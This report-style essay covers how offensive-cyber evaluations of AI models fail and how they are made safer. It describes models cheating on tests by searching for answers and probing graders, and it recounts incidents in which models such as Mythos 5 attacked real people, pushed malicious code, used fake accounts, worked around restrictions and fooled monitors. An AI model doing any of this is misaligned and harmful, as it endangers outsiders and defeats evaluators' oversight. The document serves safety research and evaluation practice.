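The developers noticed another fault because an agent based on GPT-4o, a fairly weak model, kept succeeding at a relatively complex task. It was one of three tasks in which the agent has to make the web application contact a forbidden server. The agent was instead contacting the server itself, over the network that connected the containers. The developers made the server reject all traffic except the web application's, and success rates fell by up to 10%. They also corrected two tasks that had counted a failed login as a success.

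CAISI, the AI testing centre at the US standards agency NIST, found similar loopholes in its own private version of CVE-Bench. In one task, the model was supposed to exploit a flaw that traps the server in an endless loop. GPT-4o instead flooded the server with data until it stopped responding, and passed. This is good evidence that the model could take that server offline, which may be all an attacker wants, but not that it could exploit the flaw. Several models found loopholes in the same few tasks, so correcting those tasks might remove much of the problem.

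CVE-Bench has also produced errors in the other direction. *The CVE-Bench Grader Gap* (Bulanek, 2026) describes runs in which the scoring program crashed and the benchmark recorded a failed attack. Bulanek's company sells security testing and was evaluating its own agent, so it had a reason to look for successes that the benchmark had missed. But regardless of who runs the evaluation, a benchmark should record scoring errors separately from failed attacks.

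Faults can also come from the records used to build a task. CyberGym has 1,507 tasks based on past flaws in open-source software. The model receives a description of a flaw and the program's source code, and must write an input that crashes the vulnerable version but not the fixed one. *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (Ding and Wu, 2026) found inconsistent materials in 338 tasks, or 22.4%. In 205 of these, the "fixed" version still contained a flaw matching the description, so a correct input could crash both versions and fail the test. In another 110, the description and the fix both concerned a different flaw from the one in the original crash report.

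Ding and Wu then examined one run of the Chinese model GLM-5.3 through the whole benchmark.

| CyberGym tasks | Number | Passed by GLM-5.3 | Passes that triggered the wrong flaw |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No inconsistency found | 1,169 | 1,052 (90%) | 39 |
| Inconsistent materials | 338 | 234 (69%) | 50 |

The model failed 31% of the inconsistent tasks and 10% of the others, and the inconsistent tasks also produced more wrong passes. When Ding and Wu required evidence that the model had triggered the intended flaw, its overall score fell from 85.3% to 78.8%. Repairing the materials wouldn't remove all the wrong passes, since 39 came from tasks with no apparent fault. In one of these, the model crashed a text-display library through an unrelated flaw and passed because the fixed version also repaired that flaw. Ding and Wu relied heavily on AI models to compare the flaws, and they acknowledge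 that the verdicts need independent checking.

Some tasks don't work. *CTFusion* (Lee, Bae and Yun, 2026) repaired or discarded 26 challenges from NYU CTF Bench, a collection of old competition puzzles, because of missing files and other faults. *CyberEvolver* (2026) excluded eight of the collection's 200 tasks because they wouldn't start reliably. Such faults matter more as models improve. Eight impossible tasks hardly affect the score of an agent that solves 5%, as the best one did when the collection first appeared, but they limit a perfect agent to 96%.

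The checklist recommends including an automatic solver to prove that each task is possible, much as RangeFactory does for its networks. A solver won't reveal shortcuts, so the checklist also recommends looking for odd results, such as a model that fails the easy tasks and passes the hard ones.

### When models break the rules

A configuration error made one of AISI's own tasks impossible. The model kept looking for another way to get the flag, and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's evaluation systems. The attempt set off a security alert but did no damage, and AISI has since strengthened those systems.

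AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, examines how often models cheat. It defines cheating as taking an action that is out of scope or against the rules and that reaches the goal by a route the task shouldn't allow. Common examples were searching the internet for solutions, attacking a system that wasn't the target and probing the evaluation software for the answer. AISI uses the word without implying that the model meant to deceive anyone.

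AISI had an AI monitor read each run and label any cheating. The analysis covered five models from OpenAI and Anthropic, with 475 runs each, according to Cloud Security Alliance's *Every Frontier Model Cheated* (2026). All five attempted to cheat in some runs. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4, or about 67 runs, and ThreatCluster's *AI Models Caught Cheating in Cybersecurity Evaluations* (2026) gives 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. AISI treats its figures as lower bounds because the monitor can miss cases.

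Cheating didn't consistently rise or fall with model capability. AISI thinks the details of a model's training probably matter more. It also found that asking a model whether it had cheated was unreliable. Models didn't consistently mention what they had done, and less than half the time they described it as wrong.

These rates measure attempts, so they don't show how much cheating raised any score. AISI has people read the transcripts behind its published capability results, and it knows of no success in those results that came from cheating, though it can't rule out that reviewers missed a case. The review also takes time, which could be a problem if evaluators have only a few days before a release.

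In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026) found higher rates of cheating when models had more opportunity. At the security company Dreadnode, they gave 22 models a web search tool and 23 puzzles from Cybench, a public collection of past competition challenges. Each model tried every puzzle once under each of three sets of instructions. One set didn't mention cheating. The standard warning told the model to solve the puzzle legitimately and not to look for the answer. The severe warning listed forbidden actions and said any of them would mean automatic failure.

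| Instructions | Passed | Passed without cheating | Attempted to cheat |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No mention of cheating | 41.5% | 26.1% | 33.0% |
| Standard warning | 42.2% | 36.0% | 18.6% |
| Severe warning | 36.6% | 34.4% | 8.5% |

When the models were given no warning, 78 of the 210 passes involved cheating. A downloaded answer is not evidence of hacking skill, though "cheating" is a debatable word for it, since nobody had forbidden the models to search and the evaluators had given them the means.

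Kouremetis and colleagues conclude that cheating inflated some models' scores by up to five times. This probably overstates the problem, because a model that looked up an answer might have been able to solve the puzzle anyway. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 19 puzzles without a warning, but only eight of them without cheating. When given the standard warning, it passed 20, all without cheating. The average model's pass rate without a warning was about five or six points higher than its clean pass rate with the standard warning, much less than the 15-point gap in the first row of the table.

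When a model cheats during a run, scoring the run as a failure can understate the model's ability, while scoring it as a success can overstate that ability. The best response is probably to remove the shortcut and rerun the task.

Warnings are easy to add and help a good deal, but eight models still passed at least one puzzle by cheating under the severe warning. Web searches for solutions became much rarer, while attempts to find answers in the test machinery rose slightly, from 15 to 20. The test machinery sometimes does contain the answer. CAISI found that it had left the solution to a Cybench puzzle in a configuration file that models could read. SC Media reports a study in which an agent submitted a flag it had found in an exposed database belonging to the test environment.

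Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves*, argue that security tests are especially prone to cheating because the skill they measure is also useful for attacking the test. They propose hiding random values where an honest solver has no reason to look. If a model reproduces one, the evaluator knows not to trust the score. They also suggest telling an agent to cheat before the test is used, and accepting the test if the agent can't break it with, say, $10,000 of computing. That would find many faults, but evaluators would need to repeat it whenever a stronger model came out.

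### Leftovers from earlier runs

A model can also benefit from another model's work without looking for a shortcut. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Code on hacking challenges at the research organisation RAND. One model used the progress a different model had made on the same target, which saved time and money.

RAND warns defenders that a company that doesn't fully clean up after one attack may make the next one easier. In an evaluation, incomplete cleanup is a reset failure. The second model starts from a better position than the first, so its success rate and cost are weaker measures of its own skill. The usual statistical calculations also become less reliable, because they assume that one run doesn't affect another.

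The checklist therefore requires evaluators to remove all data left by earlier tasks. It cites KernelBench, a programming test that left correct answers in a graphics processor's memory, where a later program could read them. Restoring a saved copy of the whole environment removes most leftovers, if the evaluator saved the copy before any model touched the target. Randomising the order of the models would also help, because no model would then always benefit from what earlier ones left behind.

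Resets between runs don't help if simultaneous runs can reach one another. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face and found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been exchanging messages and files.

Tasks can also overlap without any leftovers. Several of the vulnerabilities in CVE-Bench are in the same version of one application, so a model could solve several tasks with a single attack. To prevent this, CVE-Bench restricts the application's settings differently in each task.

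### Answers a model remembers

Turning off web search stops a model from looking up a solution during the test, but the model may have already read the solution in training. This is harder to detect because the transcript may look like a legitimate, unusually quick success.

Lee and colleagues tested three older models on NYU CTF Bench and in five live competitions, whose puzzles had no published solutions yet. The models solved 14.4% of the benchmark's puzzles and 6.3% of the live ones. Memorised solutions may explain some of the gap, but the live puzzles may also have been harder.

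When two of the models were then told not to use any prior knowledge of the old puzzles, the number of solved tasks fell from 49 to 35 out of 360. This is weak evidence too. A model can't reliably avoid using what it learned in training, the instruction might also reduce its use of legitimate knowledge, and a difference of 14 tasks could be partly chance.

Their clearest evidence is of agents looking up answers rather than remembering them. When they added web search to one agent, its success rate on the old puzzles rose from 12.6% to 24.1%, and the logs contained 71 attempts to cheat. In one case, the agent downloaded the benchmark's public software package, which contained every flag.

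The corrected CVE-Bench creates new secrets for each run, so remembering a flag from an earlier run doesn't help. But a model can still remember how to exploit a flaw, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 may have done on the Equifax network. This is a serious problem only if the test is meant to measure how well models discover flaws.

Private tasks guard against models remembering solutions or looking them up. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* reports a significant improvement on complex private challenges that models had almost never solved before. If the challenges stayed private, memorised solutions can't explain the improvement. Models might still benefit from practice on similar tasks, and Abdelnabi and colleagues suspect that familiarity with a test's format can raise scores even when the questions are new.

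Evaluators can also use tasks too recent for a model to have seen. HIT-SCIR-LACG and Kuaishou Technology's *LiveCVEBench* keeps adding flaws published after models' training data ends, though it tests whether models can fix them rather than exploit them. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on recent V8 flaws for the same reason. Such tasks remain unseen only until the next models train on newer data.

Live competitions provide a steady supply of new puzzles, with 192 online events between January and August 2025. Lee and colleagues' system enters several agents through one account and tracks their progress separately. It sends only the first correct answer to the organisers, so the agents don't fill the scoreboard with extra teams. But evaluators can't control the difficulty, and solutions become public soon after a competition ends.

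### How tests age

A test can become outdated even if its answers stay secret, because software makers fix flaws, companies change their defences, and attackers find new methods. Abdelnabi and colleagues point out that researchers used old intrusion detection data for more than a decade, although it was obsolete within two years.

Evaluators can freeze an environment or keep it up to date, and both choices have drawbacks. The checklist recommends freezing it, because outside changes can break tasks. In OSWorld, which tests how well AI agents use a computer, 13 of the 46 web browser tasks stopped working because real websites had changed. This made a leading agent's success rate on the browser tasks look 28 percentage points too low.

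Abdelnabi and colleagues want security tests to change with the systems they represent. A range frozen in 2024 keeps that year's software and security tools. A success there shows that a model can attack a company that hasn't updated since, but is weaker evidence that it can attack one that has. Updating the range makes it more representative, but may remove the flaw that a task depends on.

A test can also become too easy for newer models while it is still realistic. In RAND's earlier study, people using chatbots from August 2025 almost never solved the harder challenges, even with eight hours to work on them. By April 2026, Claude Code with Sonnet and Opus 4.6 could solve every challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. Part of the improvement came from letting the model act directly instead of advising a person.

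Ranges have not lasted much longer. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* used The Last Ones and Cooling Tower to compare seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Two months later, Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones, and by December both Astra models had solved Zero Energy.

A high score doesn't always show that a test has become too easy, because the model may have cheated. Kouremetis and colleagues note that Anthropic called Cybench saturated on the basis of Claude Opus 4.6's results, without reporting any check for cheating. When Kouremetis and colleagues ran the same model without a warning, it passed 20 of 23 puzzles, but only 15 without cheating. According to the Frontier Model Forum, Mythos later completed every Cybench task. By then Cybench was probably too easy for the best models, but an evaluator should check how they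 passed before replacing it.

### Keeping scores comparable

Replacing an old test makes it harder to measure progress. If one model scores 60% on last year's tasks and a newer one scores 60% on this year's, the newer model may be much better or no better, depending on whether this year's tasks are harder. Correcting faults in a test has the same effect. An agent's score on the original CVE-Bench isn't comparable with another's on the corrected version, even though most tasks are the same.

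Abdelnabi and colleagues propose keeping one stable set of tasks for comparisons over time and adding a changing set based on recent flaws and competitions. Like Rodriguez and colleagues, they compare their tasks to the basket of goods behind an inflation index. Statisticians can connect an old basket to a new one by pricing both in the same period. Evaluators could likewise run the same models on the old and new tasks to estimate how much harder the new ones are.

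This only works if the evaluators can still run the old models. Lee and colleagues had to leave Claude 3.5 Sonnet out of their memory experiment because Anthropic had withdrawn it. The tests also need to overlap in difficulty. If every older model fails the new range and every newer one completes the old range, evaluators can't tell from the scores how large the difference is. A series of variants, each slightly harder than the last, would be more informative than one large jump, but would take longer to build.

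Private task sets protect comparisons from leaked answers, but they make faults harder to find. Ding and Wu could audit CyberGym because its tasks were public. An evaluator could get some of the same scrutiny for a private set by letting outside experts inspect it under confidentiality, or by publishing tasks after retiring them.

Generating new tasks automatically is cheaper than writing them by hand, but Abdelnabi and colleagues warn that if the model writing the tasks has the same blind spots as the model being tested, the test may miss important weaknesses. They recommend using several models to write the tasks, which reduces the risk but may not remove it.

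Evaluators can also preserve some comparisons by keeping full records of each run. Ding and Wu recalculated GLM-5.3's score from inputs it had already submitted, and CAISI found cheating in logs it had collected for other purposes. With such records, an evaluator can often rescore old runs after correcting a faulty verifier. If the task itself was faulty, as with Zero Energy's misconfigured router, the evaluator has to run the models again.

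## Isolation from the internet and models' awareness of being tested

Cutting a range off from the internet stops models from looking up solutions, but it also stops them from downloading tools, reading about flaws and using outside services, as real attackers do. A model without these resources may fail where it would otherwise succeed, so an offline test can underestimate the danger. The Astra models solved Zero Energy without internet access, but if they had failed, AISI couldn't have been sure whether they lacked skill or just a tool.

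Leaving the internet connection on puts people outside the test at risk. AISI judged this risk acceptable for earlier models and, by its own account, didn't revisit that judgment quickly enough as models improved.

### AISI's July 2026 test

In late July 2026, AISI tested seven models in 122 runs to compare a new range with an existing one. The models had internet access, and the developers' cyber classifiers, which normally block hacking, were switched off. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, published that August, AISI provided internet access so that models could download tools, as a capable human attacker would. It hadn't forbidden the models to use the internet for anything else or to deceive people.

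In 10 of the runs, a model acted against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Claude Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, tampering with software that the target might install. It submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the unsanctioned actions began, and stopped all the runs within an hour. AISI has found no resulting harm, but says that in several cases only people's vigilance prevented it.

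Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went out of scope in nine of its 43 runs and Sol in one of 35. The task may have encouraged this, because in some runs a mistake in the instructions led the model to believe that no solution existed within the rules. But models also acted against outsiders in runs where they had the information they needed, so the mistake doesn't fully explain their behavior.

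The connection also meant the runs were no longer independent, because one agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used. Resetting the range couldn't remove these, because they were on somebody else's website.

### Replaying the attack

Mythos 5 had called the people it targeted "personas", so it might have attacked them because it thought they were part of the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this at AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by replaying the run from just before the model submitted the malicious code. The model continued from a summary of its earlier work, and the researchers added up to 16 pieces of information to the summary suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test. Another AI system simulated the results of the model's commands, so nothing reached the internet.

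With about four additions indicating that the target was real, Mythos 5 said more often than not, when asked, that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. But even with all 16 additions, it continued attacking in all 25 attempts. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in three of 25.

The replay begins late in the run, after the model had chosen its target and planned the attack. It is therefore good evidence that learning the truth didn't stop an attack in progress, but weaker evidence that Mythos 5 would have started the attack if it had known from the beginning.

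Järviniemi and colleagues think the model engaged in "motivated reasoning". When they asked it whether the maintainer was real, 90% of its answers cited a file for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was simulated, although many human programmers use such assistants. Many answers gave several reasons, and about 12% treated the date, 2026, as suspicious. All the clearly invalid arguments they found supported the conclusion that would let the model continue. They suspect that training favoured conclusions that help complete a task, but they had little information about how Anthropic trained the model.

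### How AISI and Anthropic responded

AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations and resumed most of its testing around the beginning of October. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that by then it had tightened its controls on internet access, started monitoring runs in real time and changed how it designed evaluations. Internet access now needs a specific justification instead of being the default. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) adds that an environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

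Anthropic published its own assessment on 23 October and called the use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty", as reported in Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026). Both organisations found that newer Claude models attacked less often than Mythos 5. They disagree about whether better training or greater awareness of being tested explains the improvement, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

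### Incidents at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic had already disclosed on 30 July that its models had entered real systems during its own tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the environment online. According to the instructions, there was no internet access. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity.

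| Model | Outcome |
| --- | --- |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, and entered a security company's database |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Mistook a real company for its fictional target, copied user data and deleted an account |
| Internal research model | Broke into unrelated systems, then stopped after recognising a real company |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into an outside system after trying and failing to end the task |

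Anthropic first described the July cases as closer to operational failures, because the models kept referring to the internet as simulated. In September, Anthropic withdrew that explanation after finding that Mythos 5's reading of the evidence was biased. When separate copies of the model saw each output from the incident in isolation, they judged 79% of the outputs to be signs of a real system. During the incident, Mythos 5 clearly recognised such signs in only about 1% of its actions.

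The false statement about internet access gave the model a reason to expect a simulation, so its initial mistake is easier to excuse than its later refusal to reconsider. That excuse does not apply to the AISI runs, because AISI deliberately provided the connection.

In one respect, Anthropic's replays of its own incident gave a more encouraging result than AISI's. When the latest output stated unambiguously that a machine was on the public internet, Mythos 5 never continued with its original plan, although in 22% of attempts it looked for a simulated alternative. The position of the information may explain some of the difference. In another test, a reminder of the task's scope stopped the model 90% of the time if it came immediately before the next action, but only 40% if it came three turns earlier. AISI put its additions in a summary, after which the model had up to 50 turns to continue.

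Opus 4.7, by contrast, knew that the company was real but thought it had permission. Stronger evidence that the company was real did not change the model's behaviour, but a notice that access was forbidden reduced the share of replays in which it touched the company's systems from about 69% to 23%.

In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* described further cases on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most of these cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic considered the effects minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

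OpenAI disclosed a security incident on 21 July in which its models had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. Headlines in Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances* report that Hugging Face used the Chinese model GLM-5.2 in its defence, and that a review of the attack pointed to poor visibility into what the AI agents were doing.

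Anthropic later built a simplified simulation of the attack, with deliberately easy exploits, to test whether its models were willing to carry it out. None of its eight released models carried it out. A version of Claude Opus 4.8 trained to seek high scores by unintended means did so in 38% of runs. This suggests training can make such attacks more likely, but it doesn't show why OpenAI's models attacked.

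OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that its frontier training now runs without live internet access. It had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access. Järviniemi and colleagues also cite incidents involving Meta's and Google's models, so the problem extends beyond the companies that have published the most about it.

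### How recognising a test can change behaviour

Replacing the internet with an imitation protects outsiders, but a model may notice the imitation. Järviniemi and colleagues distinguish between simulation awareness, in which a model thinks its environment is artificial, and evaluation awareness, in which it suspects someone is testing its behavior.

A model's beliefs about its test environment can bias the result in either direction. If it thinks no real people are involved, it may attack more freely than it would outside the test, which would exaggerate the danger. A model may instead behave better than usual because it suspects that evaluators are watching for misconduct, and the test would then understate the danger. Tests of hacking ability can also underestimate a model's skill if it holds back to avoid revealing what it can do.

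AISI looked for both kinds of awareness in 100 simulated hacking challenges, each with a clearly defined target. The table gives the share of runs in which a model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the share in which it stated in its reasoning that its tool results were fabricated.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Said results were fabricated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Under 10% |
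| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | 89% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Under 10% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Under 10% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Under 10% |

GPT-6 Astra's attacks are hard to interpret because the model usually said, correctly, that the results were fabricated. The attacks still broke the rules of the task, but the model might have acted differently if real people had been involved. Mythos 5's high rate is stronger evidence of a willingness to attack outsiders, because Mythos 5 made such statements much less often.

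The low rates for newer Claude models are uncertain for the opposite reason. Mythos 5 raised the possibility that it was being tested on whether it would behave as intended (an alignment test) in only 2% of runs. The newer models did so much more often, which could have lowered their rates. Anthropic has some evidence that training helped, because adding more alignment exercises reduced biased reasoning in a separate evaluation. But that evaluation also used simulated scenarios, so greater awareness of being tested could have affected its results too.

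Absolute rates also depend heavily on the simulation. In a similar Anthropic test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, Mythos 5.1 in 33% and Opus 5 in 31%. Anthropic counted more kinds of harm than AISI's delivery measure did, and its automated auditor tried to elicit misconduct. Both tests are evidence that Mythos 5 behaves worse than its successors under these conditions, but neither gives a good estimate of how often a model would attack outsiders in ordinary use.

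According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (November 2026), OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra reports more signs than before that the model was aware of being evaluated. It also reports that the model was better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning. These findings make good behaviour in a test harder to trust, but they don't show that awareness of being tested caused the good behaviour.

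### Why a model's remarks reveal so little

A model may mention that it is in a test without this affecting what it does next. In one of Anthropic's replays, Mythos 5 said the target might be real in about 11% of attempts, which rose to about 88% when it was given stronger evidence that the target was real. It took out-of-bounds actions in about 45% of attempts in both cases. Counting its remarks about realism would therefore have wrongly suggested a large change in behaviour.

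A model's failure to mention a test is also weak evidence that it is unaware of one. Mythos 5 rarely mentioned the possibility of an alignment test while working, but when Järviniemi and colleagues asked it afterwards what the evaluation was for, it identified alignment as at least part of the purpose 45% of the time. It may have suspected this all along or worked it out only when asked.

Models' answers also depend on how they are questioned. When asked whether an attack would harm a real person, most models in AISI's replay said yes and then often attacked. When asked whether the maintainer was real, only three models acted in clear conflict with their answers. In Anthropic's incident, Mythos 5 admitted possible harm in 13% of its answers, and in 27% when the question was described as private.

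Anthropic also used tools that translate the model's internal activity into text. In 19% of the actions where Mythos 5 called the environment simulated, the tools gave some indication that the model represented the environment as real. The tools can produce made-up explanations, and Anthropic treats the result as inconclusive.

The best available evidence comes from changing what a model has reason to believe and observing what it then does, as in the replays. This works less well when the model recognises the replay as artificial, which is why AISI left GPT-6 Astra out of its main replay analysis.

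A model's claim that it is in a simulation isn't a good reason to dismiss its harmful behaviour. OpenAI found such claims in 0.76% of its internal traffic from real use, and Mythos 5 made them while attacking real people. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating misconduct as important evidence even when the model says that nothing is real.

### Substitutes for live access

The safest option is to give the model a well-equipped machine with no internet connection. Evaluators can install common tools and documentation in advance, which can cover much of what AISI wanted the internet for. A model that needs a program they didn't anticipate must build it or do without. An internal copy of public software libraries would help, but it needs updating and leaves out most of the web.

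Evaluators can instead allow connections to a few approved sites, and AISI is building finer controls of this kind into its ranges. Models can then still download files from the real sites. But many useful sites also let visitors publish material or contact people, so approving a site may not be safe unless the controls also limit what the model can do there.

Recorded services return saved pages and files, so nobody outside receives anything and every run can use the same material. They work well for reading and downloading. A recording can't respond sensibly to a request that wasn't made during recording. Li and colleagues met the same limit in a simulator built from past actions. A recording also goes out of date, and it can't reproduce any part of an attack that depends on a live account or another person's reply.

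Running real software on an isolated copy of a service gives the model much more freedom. For example, it could create an account on a private code-hosting server and change files there. Evaluators would have to fill the server with believable projects and users, because an empty or repetitive one would probably look artificial. The copy might also lack the real service's security measures, which would make it easier to attack.

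Language models can imitate almost any service or person, so evaluators don't have to build it. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (AISI, 2026) used Petri, a tool that imitates the whole scenario this way. This is useful for finding out what a model would be willing to attempt, but it is poor evidence that an exploit would work, because the imitating model generates the result without running the software. Anthropic notes that its simulated people sometimes sound like language models, so the model being tested can correctly conclude that they are fake.

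Giving models live internet access and automatically blocking dangerous actions keeps the most realism. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a system that stops an action before it runs if a model aggressively probes its environment or unexpectedly reaches the internet, then ends the task and alerts a person. Outsiders' safety still depends on the system recognising the danger. Anthropic also used the record of its own Mythos 5 incident to test a different monitor, which reviews runs afterwards. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions because it accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated. When Anthropic removed that reasoning from the record, the monitor flagged about 50%.

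For most tests of hacking ability, an isolated range with real software and preinstalled tools seems the best compromise, because evaluators can check whether an exploit works without putting anyone at risk. Imitated services are better for testing whether a model respects limits. Live internet access is hard to justify unless the research question depends on it.

If evaluators often build convincing copies of the internet, a model that reaches the real one by accident has more reason to think it is another copy. Anthropic's internal research model made this mistake, and in 75% of replays it concluded that it was in a simulation. Evaluators can rely less on a model's judgment about whether it is in a simulation by naming the systems it may attack and forbidding everything else. But the prohibition didn't stop Mythos 5 every time, so the network still has to block connections to the real internet.

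## Using the environments for training

An environment that can measure a model's hacking ability can also improve it. A developer can train a model to imitate recorded successful runs, or use reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behavior the verifier marks as successful. The same methods can train models to defend systems.

### What training requires

AISI needed only 12 runs to show that GPT-6.2 Astra could reliably solve Zero Energy, but training can take many thousands. At that model's median time and cost, a thousand runs would take about 21 months on one copy of the network and cost $168,000. A developer could run many copies at once, but each would need its own Windows machines, and someone would have to keep them all working. Resets also add a lot of time. On the network that Nyberg and colleagues used to test automated defenders, each two-hour run followed half an hour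 of settling time, so waiting took up a fifth of the total time.

Training also needs varied environments. A model that practised only on The Last Ones could learn where that network's passwords are without getting better at finding passwords elsewhere. The tasks have to be about as hard as the model can manage, because training can't reinforce successful attempts if the model never makes any.

Faults in the verifier do more damage in training than in evaluation. CVE-Bench's scores were too high because it accepted a pause command that the database had never run. Training on the same verifier would have taught a model to write useless pause commands. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Kimi K3 escaped a test sandbox in August 2026 to find a benchmark's answers online. A training system that counted such a run as a success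 would encourage more escapes.

These requirements are hard to combine with realism. Real operating systems are slow to start and reset. Simulated staff and active defenders make results depend more on chance, so the model needs more runs to learn which of its actions helped. Specialists can build a few coherent company networks by hand, but not hundreds. Developers can reduce the conflict between realism and these requirements by spending more on infrastructure. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes reinforcement learning across hundreds of subject areas at once, which required the company to improve its sandboxes and build a shared system for checking environment quality. Researchers with smaller budgets usually give up some realism.

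### Learning from competition puzzles

Two projects from Amazon's AWS AI Labs and Monash University, both published in August 2025, trained models on capture-the-flag challenges. *Cyber-Zero* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) generated its training data without a running target. It drew on 6,188 solutions that competitors had written up after 543 competitions. One language model played a competitor, while a second, which could see the written solution, imitated the computer by making up the output of each command. This produced 9,464 recorded runs for training.

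The method works even after organisers shut down a competition's servers, which they often do when it ends. But the second model can produce output that no real computer would, and there is no real system to check it against.

*Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the same team's other project, used real software. The researchers turned 658 old puzzles from an archive at Arizona State University into containers, using a language model to write the configuration files. In three separate builds, 650 of the containers started and responded correctly every time. Models solved 274 of the puzzles, and the researchers kept 486 successful runs for training. Some of the 384 unsolved puzzles may be broken rather than difficult. The researchers also found four errors in the archive, where people had recorded some of the answers by hand.

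Both projects trained Qwen3 models, whose weights Alibaba had published, and tested them on the same 323 puzzles from three public collections.

| Model | Before training | After Cyber-Zero | After CTF-Dojo |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | 13.3% | 23.2% | 18.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 20.1% | 29.1% | 25.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 22.0% | 33.4% | 31.9% |

Cyber-Zero produced somewhat larger gains, but it used about 19 times as many runs, so each run on real software may be more useful. The 14B model's results on the easiest collection, a set of puzzles for secondary-school students, provide some further evidence for this. Training on CTF-Dojo's 486 runs raised the model's score from 60.4% to 71.4%, while training on a tenth of Cyber-Zero's puzzles, probably more than 900 runs, left it at 58.2%. The two training sets also contain different puzzles, so this isn't a clean comparison of real and imagined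 computers.

The gains were uneven. On Cybench, which uses puzzles from professional competitions, Cyber-Zero raised the largest model's score from 5% to 17.5%, a gain of only five puzzles out of 40.

These are also old, small models. After training, the best one came close to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in 2024, and later models have completed all of Cybench. The results show that a modest amount of practice can help a weak model, but they are poor evidence of how much it would help a strong one. Neither project trained models on networks with several machines. Jiang and colleagues have 5,541 recorded runs on such networks from RangeFactory but didn't test whether training on them helps.

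### Training defenders in a simulator

A defender's training environment needs more than an attacker's. It must include an attacker, ordinary activity that the defender should leave alone, and a penalty for disruption. Without that penalty, a defender can succeed by switching everything off, much as the defenders in Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues' experiment stopped an attack by making every server unreachable.

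Nyberg and colleagues trained their defenders with such a penalty and tested them on CRATE, the cyber range of the Swedish Defence Research Agency. The defenders were neural networks rather than language models. They were small enough to run on an ordinary processor, and they read a database of machines, connections and alerts.

All two million training steps took place in a simulator. On the range, the defenders made a decision every 30 seconds, so the same training there would have taken almost two years, not counting resets. Nyberg and colleagues found earlier studies that trained defenders on more realistic networks, but those networks all had fewer than ten machines, compared with 37 on the range.

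To help the defenders cope with unfamiliar networks, the researchers varied the attacker, its starting point and the network's layout during training. The defenders saw each item's type but not its name, so they couldn't memorise that a particular server mattered. This seems to have worked for small changes, since removing some of three minor machines from the range did not significantly change any defender's results.

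The defenders then ran on the range without further training. One that had trained with a 1% rate of false and missed alerts always did better on average than the rule of acting on every alert, so some of what it learned in the simulator carried over. But its results against the wider attack varied greatly. Against the narrow attack with staff present, it would have done better than doing nothing only if losses to the attacker had counted more than about 3.4 times as much.

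False alerts were the main problem. Their rate on the range with staff was 3.3%, more than three times the rate in the better defender's training. The defender that had trained without errors did far worse. A simulator can leave out many details of a network without much harm, but leaving out the errors in a defender's information hurt performance badly here.

Other differences were accidental:

- The simulator assumed that every command worked, but on the range some commands failed, for example because a queue was full.
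- The attacker's first machine lacked monitoring software by mistake. The defenders couldn't see or disconnect it, whereas in the simulator they could shut the attacker out completely.
- A technical fault meant that the defenders never received one type of warning, about attempts to reach other subnets.

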